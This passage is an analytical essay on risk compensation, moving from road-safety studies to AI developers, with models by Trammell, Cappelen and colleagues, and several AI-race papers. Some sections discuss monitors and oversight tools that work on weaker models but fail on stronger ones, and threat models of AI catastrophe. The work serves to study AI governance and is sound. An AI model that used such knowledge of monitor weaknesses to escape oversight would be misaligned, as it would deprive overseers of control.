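Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis predicts that the offset will be complete in the long run. Each driver adjusts to risk like a thermostat, and in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), Wilde adds a feedback loop through the whole population. Everyone's actions over a year add up to that year's accident rate. After a delay, the rate changes how dangerous the roads seem to the survivors, who again compare the danger with their *target level of risk*, Wilde's term for the risk they accept.

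This feedback corrects mistakes. If drivers overestimate the benefit of a new safety device, accidents rise until people notice and slow down again. If drivers underestimate it, accidents fall for a while and then rise again. To lower the target itself, Wilde recommends rewarding people for avoiding accidents. He illustrates the theory with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly as the usual kind. Smokers who consider only their health when deciding how much to smoke will smoke twice as many, and their risk of death will stay the same.

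Supporters of risk homeostasis often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply immediately afterwards, then returned to their old level within about a year. Wilde argues that the roads seemed more dangerous than they were, so people took extra care until they learned otherwise. This is good evidence that people adjust to perceived danger, but weaker evidence for homeostasis. Driving on the right is not inherently more dangerous than driving on the left, so any theory would predict a return to roughly the old rate once people got used to it.

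A trial of antilock brakes in Munich tests the theory better. These brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer during an emergency stop and usually stops in a shorter distance. A forecast based on past crashes had suggested that fitting them to every car in Germany could cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%. In the trial, Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm (1987) randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. *User Responses* reports that drivers with the brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, with no net change. On snow and ice, they seemed to relax their care more than the brakes justified.

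Measured by number of crashes, the offset share was about 100%. However, the extra crashes seemed to be less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected. German insurance records show higher crash rates for cars with antilock brakes, but this could simply mean that riskier drivers chose to buy them. The taxi results avoid this problem because drivers were randomly assigned to cars with or without the brakes.

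In another randomised study, Kallberg (1992) tested reflector posts, which make the edge of a road easier to see at night, on Finnish roads with a speed limit of 80 km/h. Stretches totalling 548 km got the posts and another 586 km did not. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and there was no sign that accidents per kilometre fell.

### The case against homeostasis

The Munich and Finnish results show that a full offset can happen, but Wilde's theory requires it to happen as a rule. In *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, Evans (1986) tested the claim that accidents per hour of driving stay constant and found it incompatible with every set of accident data he examined. He agreed that drivers can collectively cancel a safety benefit, but found that they do not do so particularly often. He added that the only field accident data offered in support of the theory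 refuted it.

Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data*, answered Evans case by case. He argued that one of the seven cases was compatible with the theory, another was in error, and others ignored economic changes or how much people drove. He also said that Evans had misunderstood target risk. Wilde conceded that defeating a refutation does not prove a theory, and asked for controlled field experiments instead of more arguments over old records. The request was fair, but it also suggests that the theory is hard to test, since accident statistics allow so many interpretations. Shannon (1986), in *Road-accident data*, outlined problems with Wilde's analysis of US accidents and examined comparable British figures. Evans counts that study as a refutation too.

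By 1991 Evans had collected 24 comparisons between expected and actual changes in safety. The results ranged from larger gains than expected to harm, and in most cases the expected change was not fully cancelled out. Risk also differs too much between roads for drivers to be holding it constant. Deaths per mile on some rural main roads were more than nine times as high as on urban interstates, and adjusting for speed could not remove a difference of that size.

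The feedback loop also has a gap, because drivers have nothing like a thermostat's thermometer to measure the accident rate. Few people know whether road deaths rose or fell last year, and fewer could say whether their own risk had changed by 10%. Wilde allows for errors and delays in perception, but people still need some information about the accident rate to bring it back to the target.

Some experiments support Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. Hoyes's *Risk homeostasis theory* reports a driving-simulator study in which people more than made up for a change in danger on some specific behaviours. But a simulator crash hurts nobody, and Maheshri and Winston argue that removing physical and financial risk removes the trade-off that such research is meant to measure. The theory is best treated as a description of an extreme case, so its prediction alone is not enough reason to assume that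 a gain from oversight will vanish.

### Which improvements change behaviour?

The road evidence shows fairly clearly, though not perfectly, that drivers respond to changes they can feel, such as better brakes, tyres or headlights. Evans knows of no measurable response to changes drivers could not see, such as steel beams inside car doors. Most people have no idea whether their car has them. Drivers also seem to respond less to devices that only matter after a crash has begun. A reduction in the small chance of dying is abstract, whereas drivers notice a shorter stopping distance whenever they brake.

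Even when a safety improvement is noticeable, people often offset only part of it by taking more risk. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them, but they still had a bigger margin before skidding.

With painted pedestrian crossings, risk compensation more than cancelled the safety benefit. Herms (1972) compared 400 marked crossings with 400 unmarked ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians on the marked crossings and 31 on the unmarked ones. After allowing for the greater number of people using the marked crossings, a pedestrian was still about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security without making approaching drivers any more careful. An oversight label could do similar harm if it reassured a company's customers without changing how the company behaved.

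Safety measures can also backfire for reasons other than risk compensation. Israel made green traffic lights blink for their last two or three seconds to warn drivers that the signal was about to change, and crashes increased. The warning may have encouraged some drivers to rush through, but part of the harm probably came from confusion. The blinking gave every driver another decision to make, and drivers who first chose to go and then changed their minds caused rear-end collisions.

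Airbags fit the pattern less well. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that riskier driving appeared to offset the technical benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes, even though airbags are invisible until a crash. Two of the three also wrote the 2026 review, so it is not an independent check on this result. Sagberg and colleagues, whose work Vrolix summarises, found that drivers compensated more for antilock brakes than for airbags. Both findings could be true if people who buy a car with airbags know about them and feel safer, but are reminded of them less than of good brakes.

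Motor racing has produced some of the strongest evidence of compensation. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied changes in the safety of cars in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and Pope and Tollison (2010) studied its requirement that drivers wear head-and-neck restraints. Both pairs concluded that drivers raced more dangerously when they were better protected. Racing is convenient to study because the drivers are experts and the reward for going faster is obvious, but it is very different from everyday driving. By Evans's figures, drivers in the Indianapolis 500 died at 1,400 times the average rate per mile on ordinary roads, and he doubts that the same process explains behaviour in both settings. A racing driver who slows down may lose the race, whereas most motorists lose only a few minutes, so the NASCAR results are probably nearer the top of the range of compensation effects than the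 middle.

Driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking, which can act when the driver does not, give a more hopeful result. Maheshri and Winston describe a study they did with a third colleague. Manufacturers often add these features to one version of a model before another, so the researchers could compare otherwise identical cars with and without them. They included all vehicles and accidents in their records, not just crashed cars. Maheshri and Winston cite the study as credible evidence that even low levels of automation reduce accidents and deaths.

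Because this result comes from real roads, it already includes the effect of any extra risks drivers took. Calculating the offset share would also require a forecast of the benefit if behaviour had not changed. Drivers could take more risks as they come to trust the systems. Evans mentions that he came closest to a rear-end collision as a passenger in a car demonstrating a radar brake meant to prevent such collisions.

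### Risk per mile, per hour and per year

A safety measure for driving or for AI releases can cut the risk of each use without cutting the risk per year, if use rises enough. On the roads, deaths per person equal deaths per mile multiplied by miles per person.

Evans reports that US road deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde accepts that driving became safer per mile, but says that the accident rate per head shows no downward trend once one allows for periods of high unemployment. He takes this as support for homeostasis.

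A flat yearly rate of road deaths per head would support risk compensation only if people drove further because driving had become safer. Rising incomes and cheaper cars would have put more people on the road anyway, and the extra deaths from that travel don't show that drivers were compensating for better brakes. The US rate also did not stay flat. It fell by about a quarter between 1966 and 1987 and kept falling over the next decade.

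Wilde's theory also switches between accidents per hour of driving and accidents per person, which can't both stay constant if people spend more time driving. Changes in speed complicate this further. Suppose a new road halves the risk per mile and drivers respond by driving at 60 mph instead of 30. Their risk per hour is unchanged, so Wilde would call this full compensation. But the same 30-mile trip now takes half the time and carries half the risk.

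The choice of measure can distort evidence on seat belts too. Maheshri and Winston defend the low estimate of belts' benefit by pointing out that US road deaths fell only about 2% between 2000 and 2023, while belt use rose from roughly 70% to 92%. If a belt cuts its wearer's risk of death by 45%, that rise should have reduced deaths by about 14% if nothing else had changed. But Americans drove many more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by considerably more than 2%. Cars, phones and roads changed as well, so the raw total is a poor guide to the effect of belts.

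Similarly, if an AI company doubles its model releases after oversight improves, some of the increase may come from new customers or cheaper computing power. An investigator would have to estimate how many models the company would have released anyway before calling the rest risk compensation.

### Hedlund's conditions and a company under a pacing rule

The road evidence largely fits Hedlund's four conditions for risk compensation, which are that people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to change it. By Hedlund's rules of thumb, as Vrolix gives them, compensation is unlikely if any one of these conditions is not met.

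A pacing rule that allows faster development when oversight improves meets the first two conditions almost automatically. The improvement is more like better brakes than an airbag, because the company benefits from a faster schedule even if no accident ever happens. Few oversight improvements would go unnoticed by the company, the way a steel beam in a car door goes unnoticed by the driver. One example might be a better test that an auditor uses privately, without changing the company's limit.

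Companies may differ most from ordinary drivers in their motives. Evans doubts that motorists carefully trade time against danger. He finds it hard to believe that people who wait for a slow elevator and amble to their cars start counting seconds once they are driving. But he also remarks that an employer who pays a driver by the hour can easily put a value on time. An AI company is more like that employer, because it has rivals and launch dates and employs people to work out what an extra month is worth.

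That doesn't give every company a motive to speed up when oversight improves. Elvik, whose work Vrolix also reviews, suggests that people are more likely to adapt to a safety measure if they had already adapted to the danger. Drivers who slowed down for a narrow road will probably speed up once it is widened, while drivers who never slowed down have less to change. Similarly, a company is more likely to speed up if it had been holding back because of the risk.

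Of the four conditions for risk compensation, regulators have the most control over freedom to change behavior. Hedlund observed that drivers have plenty of this freedom because police do not enforce traffic laws rigorously, and that people under tight control do not compensate. If a risk ceiling lets a company turn the whole safety gain from better oversight into speed, a company that wants to go faster meets all four conditions. A milestone gate denies it the freedom to speed up until oversight reaches the milestone, and a well-enforced compute cap does so however good oversight becomes.

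## When would an AI developer's response cancel a safety gain?

An AI developer's response could cancel a safety gain, or outweigh it, if fear of disaster is keeping the developer well below the capability it would otherwise choose. The economist Philip Trammell showed in 2024 how a very simple model can produce either result. Models with several developers are more complicated, because competition makes speed more valuable but can also remove the restraint that risk compensation depends on.

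### Trammell's model of a single developer

In the model, people outside the developer first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is or how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is

P = e^(−C/S)

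where e is about 2.718. Survival is certain at C = 0, and becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises. C = 0 need not mean having no AI at all. It can stand for the most capable AI that carries no risk of catastrophe.

The developer values a catastrophe at zero and survival at C + k. Here k is how much better it considers life without the risky AI than a catastrophe, and C is in units of benefit to the developer. Its expected payoff is therefore

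e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

To find the best choice of C, take the derivative:

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

The bracket is positive while C + k is less than S and negative once C + k is greater. The payoff therefore peaks where the two are equal, at

C = S − k

If S is less than k, raising C above zero lowers the payoff, so the developer chooses C = 0. If S is at least k, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). When k is positive, this probability falls as S rises. The table gives the results for k = 1, with and without an upper limit of 3 on C.

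| Safety work (S) | C chosen, no limit | Survival, no limit | C chosen, limit of 3 | Survival, limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |

At S = 1, risky AI is too dangerous to be worth deploying, so nobody deploys it and survival is certain. At S = 2, deploying it is worth the risk. Trammell compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

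Raising S from 2 to 4 would cut the risk of catastrophe from 39% to 22% if the developer kept C at 1. Instead, the developer raises C to 3 and the risk rises to 53%. The offset share is about 178%.

The developer increases C until the proportional gain from slightly more capability, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss in survival, 1/S. If S doubles, C + k must double too. Since k is fixed, C must more than double, which raises the ratio of C to S and so lowers survival.

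If k = 0, the developer considers life without the risky AI no better than a catastrophe. It then chooses C = S, so the probability of survival is 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, and the offset share is exactly 100%. Safety work raises the probability of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer would prefer the catastrophe to going without the AI. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical, and in that case safety work lowers the probability of survival.

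The developer's choice makes sense given its own preferences. With k = 1, its expected payoff rises from 1 at S = 1 to about 4.1 at S = 10, because it values the extra capability more than the lost chance of survival. People who gain less from the AI, or care more about later generations, could reasonably judge the same choice a disaster.

### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell explains the result by comparing capability and survival to carrots and potatoes. If better farming makes carrots cheaper, shoppers will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. Similarly, safety work in the model lets a developer have more capability at the same survival probability. At a survival probability of 0.61, for example, the developer can have C = 1 when S = 2, C = 2 when S = 4, and C = 5 when S = 10. If k = 0, the developer increases capability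 just enough to keep survival the same. If k is positive, it increases capability further, and survival falls.

The survival formula is a strong assumption, but the result does not depend on its exact form. If survival is instead 1 − C²/S, a developer with k = 0 chooses C so that survival is two-thirds, regardless of the amount of safety work.

The more important factor is which systems the safety work protects. Work that mainly makes moderately capable systems safer gives the developer little reason to build more capable ones. Trammell suggests looking for work of this kind, especially on systems that developers were going to deploy anyway. An example would be a monitor that works well on this year's models but plainly fails on stronger ones. A monitor that also worked on the stronger models would be more useful if the developer built them regardless, but it would give a cautious developer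 a reason to build them.

### Why racing drivers compensate more than pilots

The results change if C has an upper limit. In the table, a developer that cannot go beyond C = 3 reaches that limit at S = 4. Any further safety work raises survival, because the developer can no longer respond by raising C. Survival returns to its S = 2 value of 0.61 at S = 6 and reaches 0.74 at S = 10. From S = 2 to S = 10, the offset share is about 55%.

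Survival therefore falls and then recovers as safety work increases. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses risk compensation in AI as the "dangerous valley" problem, presented there as one of four ways alignment work could do harm. In the table, the bottom of the valley is at S = 4. Someone who expects safety work to stop near that point might prefer that it had never started, though there is less reason to worry for anyone who expects it to go much further.

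Trammell thinks such limits help explain why compensation seems strong in NASCAR, where slightly more speed can win a race, and weak in commercial flying. A pilot who flew as if safety didn't matter could offer passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved. Once aeroplanes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance that a flight would crash.

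He also gives heroin as an example of something far from its limit. Heroin kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because the danger deters most people. If someone made it as safe as alcohol, so many more people might use it that it would eventually kill more than alcohol does now.

In practice the limit would probably be less sharp than in the table. Trammell expects safety would always constrain capability at least slightly, so some compensation would remain even near the limit. For AI, money, computing power or customer demand could set the limit, or a regulator could impose one directly.

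### Delays and mistaken beliefs

The model assumes that the developer responds to safety work immediately. But training and deploying a more capable system takes time, and risk is lower until that happens. A longer delay makes safety work more valuable. It also makes compensation harder to measure, since a researcher who sees no acceleration a month after publishing a safety technique learns little about its long-run effect. If AI speeds up engineering, this period of lower risk will probably get shorter.

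Trammell's model also assumes that the developer knows how much safety work has achieved. Suppose instead that a developer with k = 0 always believes S is twice its true value. It then chooses C = 2S. This mistake lowers survival from 0.37 to 0.14, but additional safety work still leaves survival unchanged.

The outcome is worse if the developer overrates each improvement. Suppose S rises from 1 to 4 but the developer thinks it has risen to 16. The developer chooses C = 16, and survival falls from 0.37 to 0.02. If the developer instead thinks S has risen only to 2, it chooses C = 2 and survival rises to 0.61. An oversight tool is therefore most dangerous when it looks much more effective than it is, which could happen with a monitor tested only on weaker models.

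Oversight can also correct overconfidence. Suppose k = 1 and a developer believes that S is 10 when it is really 4. It chooses C = 9, and survival is 0.11. If a capability evaluation reveals the true figure, the developer cuts C to 3 and survival rises to 0.47. Survival rises because the developer learns that capability is riskier than it thought and chooses less of it, not because the evaluation makes any system safer at a given level of capability.

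### Does the developer have any restraint to lose?

The main objection to applying the model to AI is that developers can compensate for added safety only if concern about risk was already restraining them. A commenter on Trammell's post did not think that AI developers were showing much restraint in 2024, and thought it plausible that they never would. In that case, safety work would make disaster less likely without prompting developers to take more risk.

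Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought that this could change. AI systems in 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns had little effect on what developers built. If a future system offered enormous benefits along with a large chance of catastrophe, a developer might choose to build systems far less capable than it could. It would then have a lot of room to increase capabilities when safety improved. There has been some restraint since 2024, such as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

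Trammell suggested that compensation may already be happening with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The technique makes models more reliable, which may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise. He did not estimate the size of this effect.

The commenter also pointed out that when developers are holding back, the one least worried about the risk is the most likely to press ahead. Safety research that helps everyone reach a similar view of the danger could then be valuable even if it led some developers to relax. Much current safety research may already be doing this. Trammell welcomed the idea and said that worries about compensation were a reason to keep safety research focused this way.

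He also said he did not know whether compensation would be large or small for AI. He noted that efforts to make systems safer usually seem to help when researchers measure them, and guessed that compensation is usually partial. The model isolates one effect and leaves out others, including any safety work by the developer. The figures in the table show that an offset above 100% doesn't require irrational behaviour, but they are not estimates for any real company.

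### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a different argument against safety measures, one that does not depend on restraint. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, but a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

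The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will eventually have a serious safety failure. (One possible definition is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

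The argument's conclusion is that we should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has to say which premise is false. The argument does not apply to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because a scalpel does not become more dangerous after it is sterilised.

The third premise can hold with or without risk compensation. If capabilities are already growing at full speed, a measure that delays the first failure by two years means that AI capabilities will have grown for two more years when the failure happens. If the measure also encourages developers to speed up, AI will be even more capable by then. The objection that developers have no restraint is therefore a good reply to Trammell's model but not to this one.

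*Optimists* reject the first premise. They think that we can keep improving safety and stay ahead of the danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that having fewer disasters is not enough, since a longer wait makes the next one worse. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles:

- Safety measures rely on fallible people, institutions and devices, which puts a limit on their reliability.
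- Near-perfect safety needs very fine control, like hitting a smaller and smaller bullseye, while almost any careless use of great power does damage.
- If AI also strengthens our defences, the balance between safety and harm will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

These are reasons to expect failure, but they don't make it certain. If the chance of failure stays at 10% a year, a failure is bound to happen eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that one ever happens is about 19%. Nobody knows whether safety work could achieve a decline like that, but the first premise holds only if it could not.

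People could also stop making AI more capable, just as a climber could stop climbing. If they can limit AI to a level at which failure is unlikely or survivable, they can keep the safety gain and avoid a catastrophic failure. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

If a measure makes a disaster less likely but more deadly, its effect on expected deaths depends on the size of both changes. Suppose it cuts the chance of a disaster from 100% to 50%. If it also triples the number of deaths the disaster would cause, expected deaths rise by half. If it makes the disaster only one and a half times as deadly, expected deaths fall by a quarter.

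*Mitigators* accept that AI will fail but reject the second premise, because people can limit the damage, as a safety net does for a climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. They add that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows faster the later a failure comes. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years until failure, a failure in year five does 25 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year two or year eight does 34 on average, although the average date is the same.

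They concede that some measures both prevent accidents and reduce the harm they cause. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely, and the climber can also grab them while falling. A higher climb with handles could therefore be safer than a lower one without them. Oversight that can detect and shut down a misbehaving system within minutes has some of this double benefit, unlike a review that ends when a model is released.

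*Holists* say that the first failure is not all that matters. In one example, a terrorist plans to bomb a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, because the town is now hit first, but is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues say that holists challenge the third premise. The example is a better objection to the second, because it shows that a worse first failure does not always mean a worse world.

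They reply that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plans. An early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one, and a good safety record might attract money that brings the final catastrophe forward. These uncertain effects must be weighed against the direct benefit of saving the village.

Another kind of holist hopes that we would learn more from a more serious first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one round of AI development worse, they make every later round worse too. They also doubt that institutions would apply the lessons quickly enough. But researchers can also learn by studying dangerous behaviour that good oversight catches before it does harm.

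Some holists instead accept the danger because they expect AI's benefits to outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a gamble, because a system powerful enough to cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

This argument is strongest against measures that delay failure without making it less likely in the long run or less damaging. AI-assisted review could be such a measure if it caught the ordinary flaws of today's models but missed flaws that appear only in much more powerful ones. It would then prevent the small accidents that might have persuaded people to stop.

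### What changes when developers have rivals

Competition gives a restrained developer more reason to use a safety gain to go faster, because being slightly faster may decide who wins. But competition can also remove the developer's restraint entirely. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, a catastrophe that would hit every competitor does not affect any competitor's decision, because holding back does not protect a competitor from a disaster that a rival causes. If so, developers are already racing at full speed, and a safety gain can do little to make them go faster.

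In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. Deploying the most capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a greater risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. Waiting gives each state a chance to learn more, and at level 3 the technology carries no risk.

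A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers it by *e*, which represents the enmity between the two states. Because *e* is always below 1, both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts at level 2 while the other is at level 1. Their behaviour depends on how likely the most capable version is to cause a disaster when a state deploys it:

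- **Above about 20%**, both states can hold back, and will use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up.
- **Between about 17% and 20%**, the laggard still holds back, but both will use the most capable version if they draw level.
- **Below about 17%**, each state always deploys the most capable version it can.

With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% when the most capable version's risk is in the top range and about 18% when that risk is just under 17%, so making the technology safer more than quadruples the chance of disaster. Further safety improvements lower the chance again, but in this example only to about 5%, even if the most capable version becomes as safe as the weaker one. These figures assume that the states coordinate on the safest behaviour that is stable for both, so they don't result from needless panic.

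Stafford and colleagues find that greater enmity never makes the race safer, but it does make safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals are already using the most dangerous version they have. Friendlier rivals show more restraint, so they have more of it to abandon when safety improves slightly. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety findings until these would substantially reduce the danger, and a milestone gate follows similar logic.

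They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning by cutting corners on safety, it may do so before it understands the technology. Once it catches up, it can compete at the same level of capability with less risk. A laggard with no realistic chance of winning that way may not cut corners.

A state's response also depends on what it knows about its rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), note that a state that overestimates a rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. Accurate information could correct this, but it could also reveal that two states are nearly level, which gives both a reason to cut safety to win. In their model, making capabilities public is less risky than keeping them private, except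 when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The effect of oversight on the race can therefore depend on whether a government learns from it how dangerous its own models are or how advanced its rivals are.

### Can monitoring help rivals stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Amodei both said they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses why coordinating such a slowdown is hard. In its model, two firms develop a technology that never becomes less dangerous as it advances. Each firm can stop permanently and keep earning money from what it has built, but the danger ends only when both have stopped.

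If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends at a limited level of technology, provided that the danger eventually outweighs the profit from continuing. Each firm is willing to stop because it knows that its rival will see this and then have reason to stop too. If firms are very slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model. With fast but imperfect monitoring, they eventually stop but go somewhat too far, because each would rather stop second. The average overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay in detection.

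If firms also suspect that a rival might never stop, faster monitoring reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, because a reasonable rival will find out sooner and follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore make it impossible for both firms to stop early, while a larger improvement can make it possible again.

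AI could help here by inspecting rivals' computing records and spotting hidden training runs. This kind of oversight gives a developer a new reason to hold back, but it doesn't make a more capable model safer to build, as a better safety technique would. Fudenberg and Koh show, however, that small improvements in oversight will not always help.

### Does the number of companies matter?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the chance of catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread among more companies in the model, the industry puts more of them into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

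If enough companies are competing, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (reported by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The researchers think this could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing heavily in the technology, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everybody.

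Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. If there are few enough that achieving AGI is still worth the risk to a company, extra resources can make AGI safer, because companies put enough of them into safety. With more companies than that, extra resources increase the danger. AI that greatly reduced the resources needed for safety work would similarly free staff and computing power, though it would also change how much safety work requires relative to other work. What companies did with the freed resources would probably depend on how hard they were competing.

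A company can also make the whole race safer by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. Trammell's model has only one developer, so it leaves out this benefit of restraint. It also leaves out a corresponding harm of risk compensation, since a developer that speeds up in response to better oversight may push its rivals to speed up too.

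The claim that more companies mean more risk is less certain. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same researchers, competitors risk crossing an unknown threshold beyond which nobody survives. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All competitors choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines whether that level is stable. The two models represent the danger differently and give different results on whether a third or fourth company increases the risk, so neither is a good basis for predicting how the number of AI companies will affect the offset share.

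### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people in a simple race. The participants were recruited online and matched in pairs, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner got a prize worth £2, or the players split it if they tied.

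A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but players chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group, a difference well within chance. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either.

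Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was in the direction that risk compensation predicts and was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they recruited this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant.

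Even if the whole difference was compensation, the offset share was only about 3% for a winner who chose Unsafe as often as the average player. Cutting the maximum from 60% to 10% would have reduced that winner's chance of a setback from 33.5% to 5.6% if behaviour had stayed the same. With the extra Unsafe choices, the chance was 6.4%.

However, the experiment could not have produced a large offset, because players had only two speeds and already chose the faster one more than half the time. Even if everyone in the 10% group had chosen Unsafe in every round, the offset share would have been only about 16%. Trammell's model predicts weak compensation when developers are close to their upper limit, as these players were. The result is consistent with that prediction, but it is not evidence about a developer with a lot of room to speed up. Setbacks also affected only the player who had them,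 so a reckless winner could lose money but could not cause a disaster for both players.

Fernández Domingos and Han put more weight on how players responded to each other, although they had not planned these analyses. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, and there the link was weaker and just short of statistical significance.

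The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe when both players had just chosen Safe, but this effect was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

Copying among AI developers would matter even if few of them responded directly to better oversight. Suppose one company gets a better monitoring system and uses it to justify a faster schedule. A rival without the system might speed up to keep pace, and would then be taking more risk without any better oversight.

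## What happened when other regulators became faster or better informed?

Other regulators have already used improvements in oversight to approve products faster or allow more activity, with mixed results. US patients got new drugs sooner after reviewers were given more staff and fixed deadlines, but drugs approved just before a deadline may have been less safe. German banks that were allowed to use their own risk models understated their risk, held less capital and lent more. The best results were in aviation, where airliners now cruise at half the old vertical spacing and the altimeter errors that might have made this dangerous have mostly stayed within a limit set in advance. Regulators have also begun to use AI to decide faster, but too recently for anyone to know the effect on safety.

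### Drug approval

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for deciding on a new drug, and patients' groups and drug companies complained about the wait. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year made companies pay for reviews. In return, the FDA hired more reviewers and accepted deadlines. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, the median approval time was 29 months in 1987 and fell to 17 months within two years of the Act. The application fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016.

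The deadlines were six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest, which was cut to ten in 1997. The FDA had to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid for its staff.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the deadlines were in place, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the approval rate had dropped to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the Act, there was no similar pattern around the sixth month.

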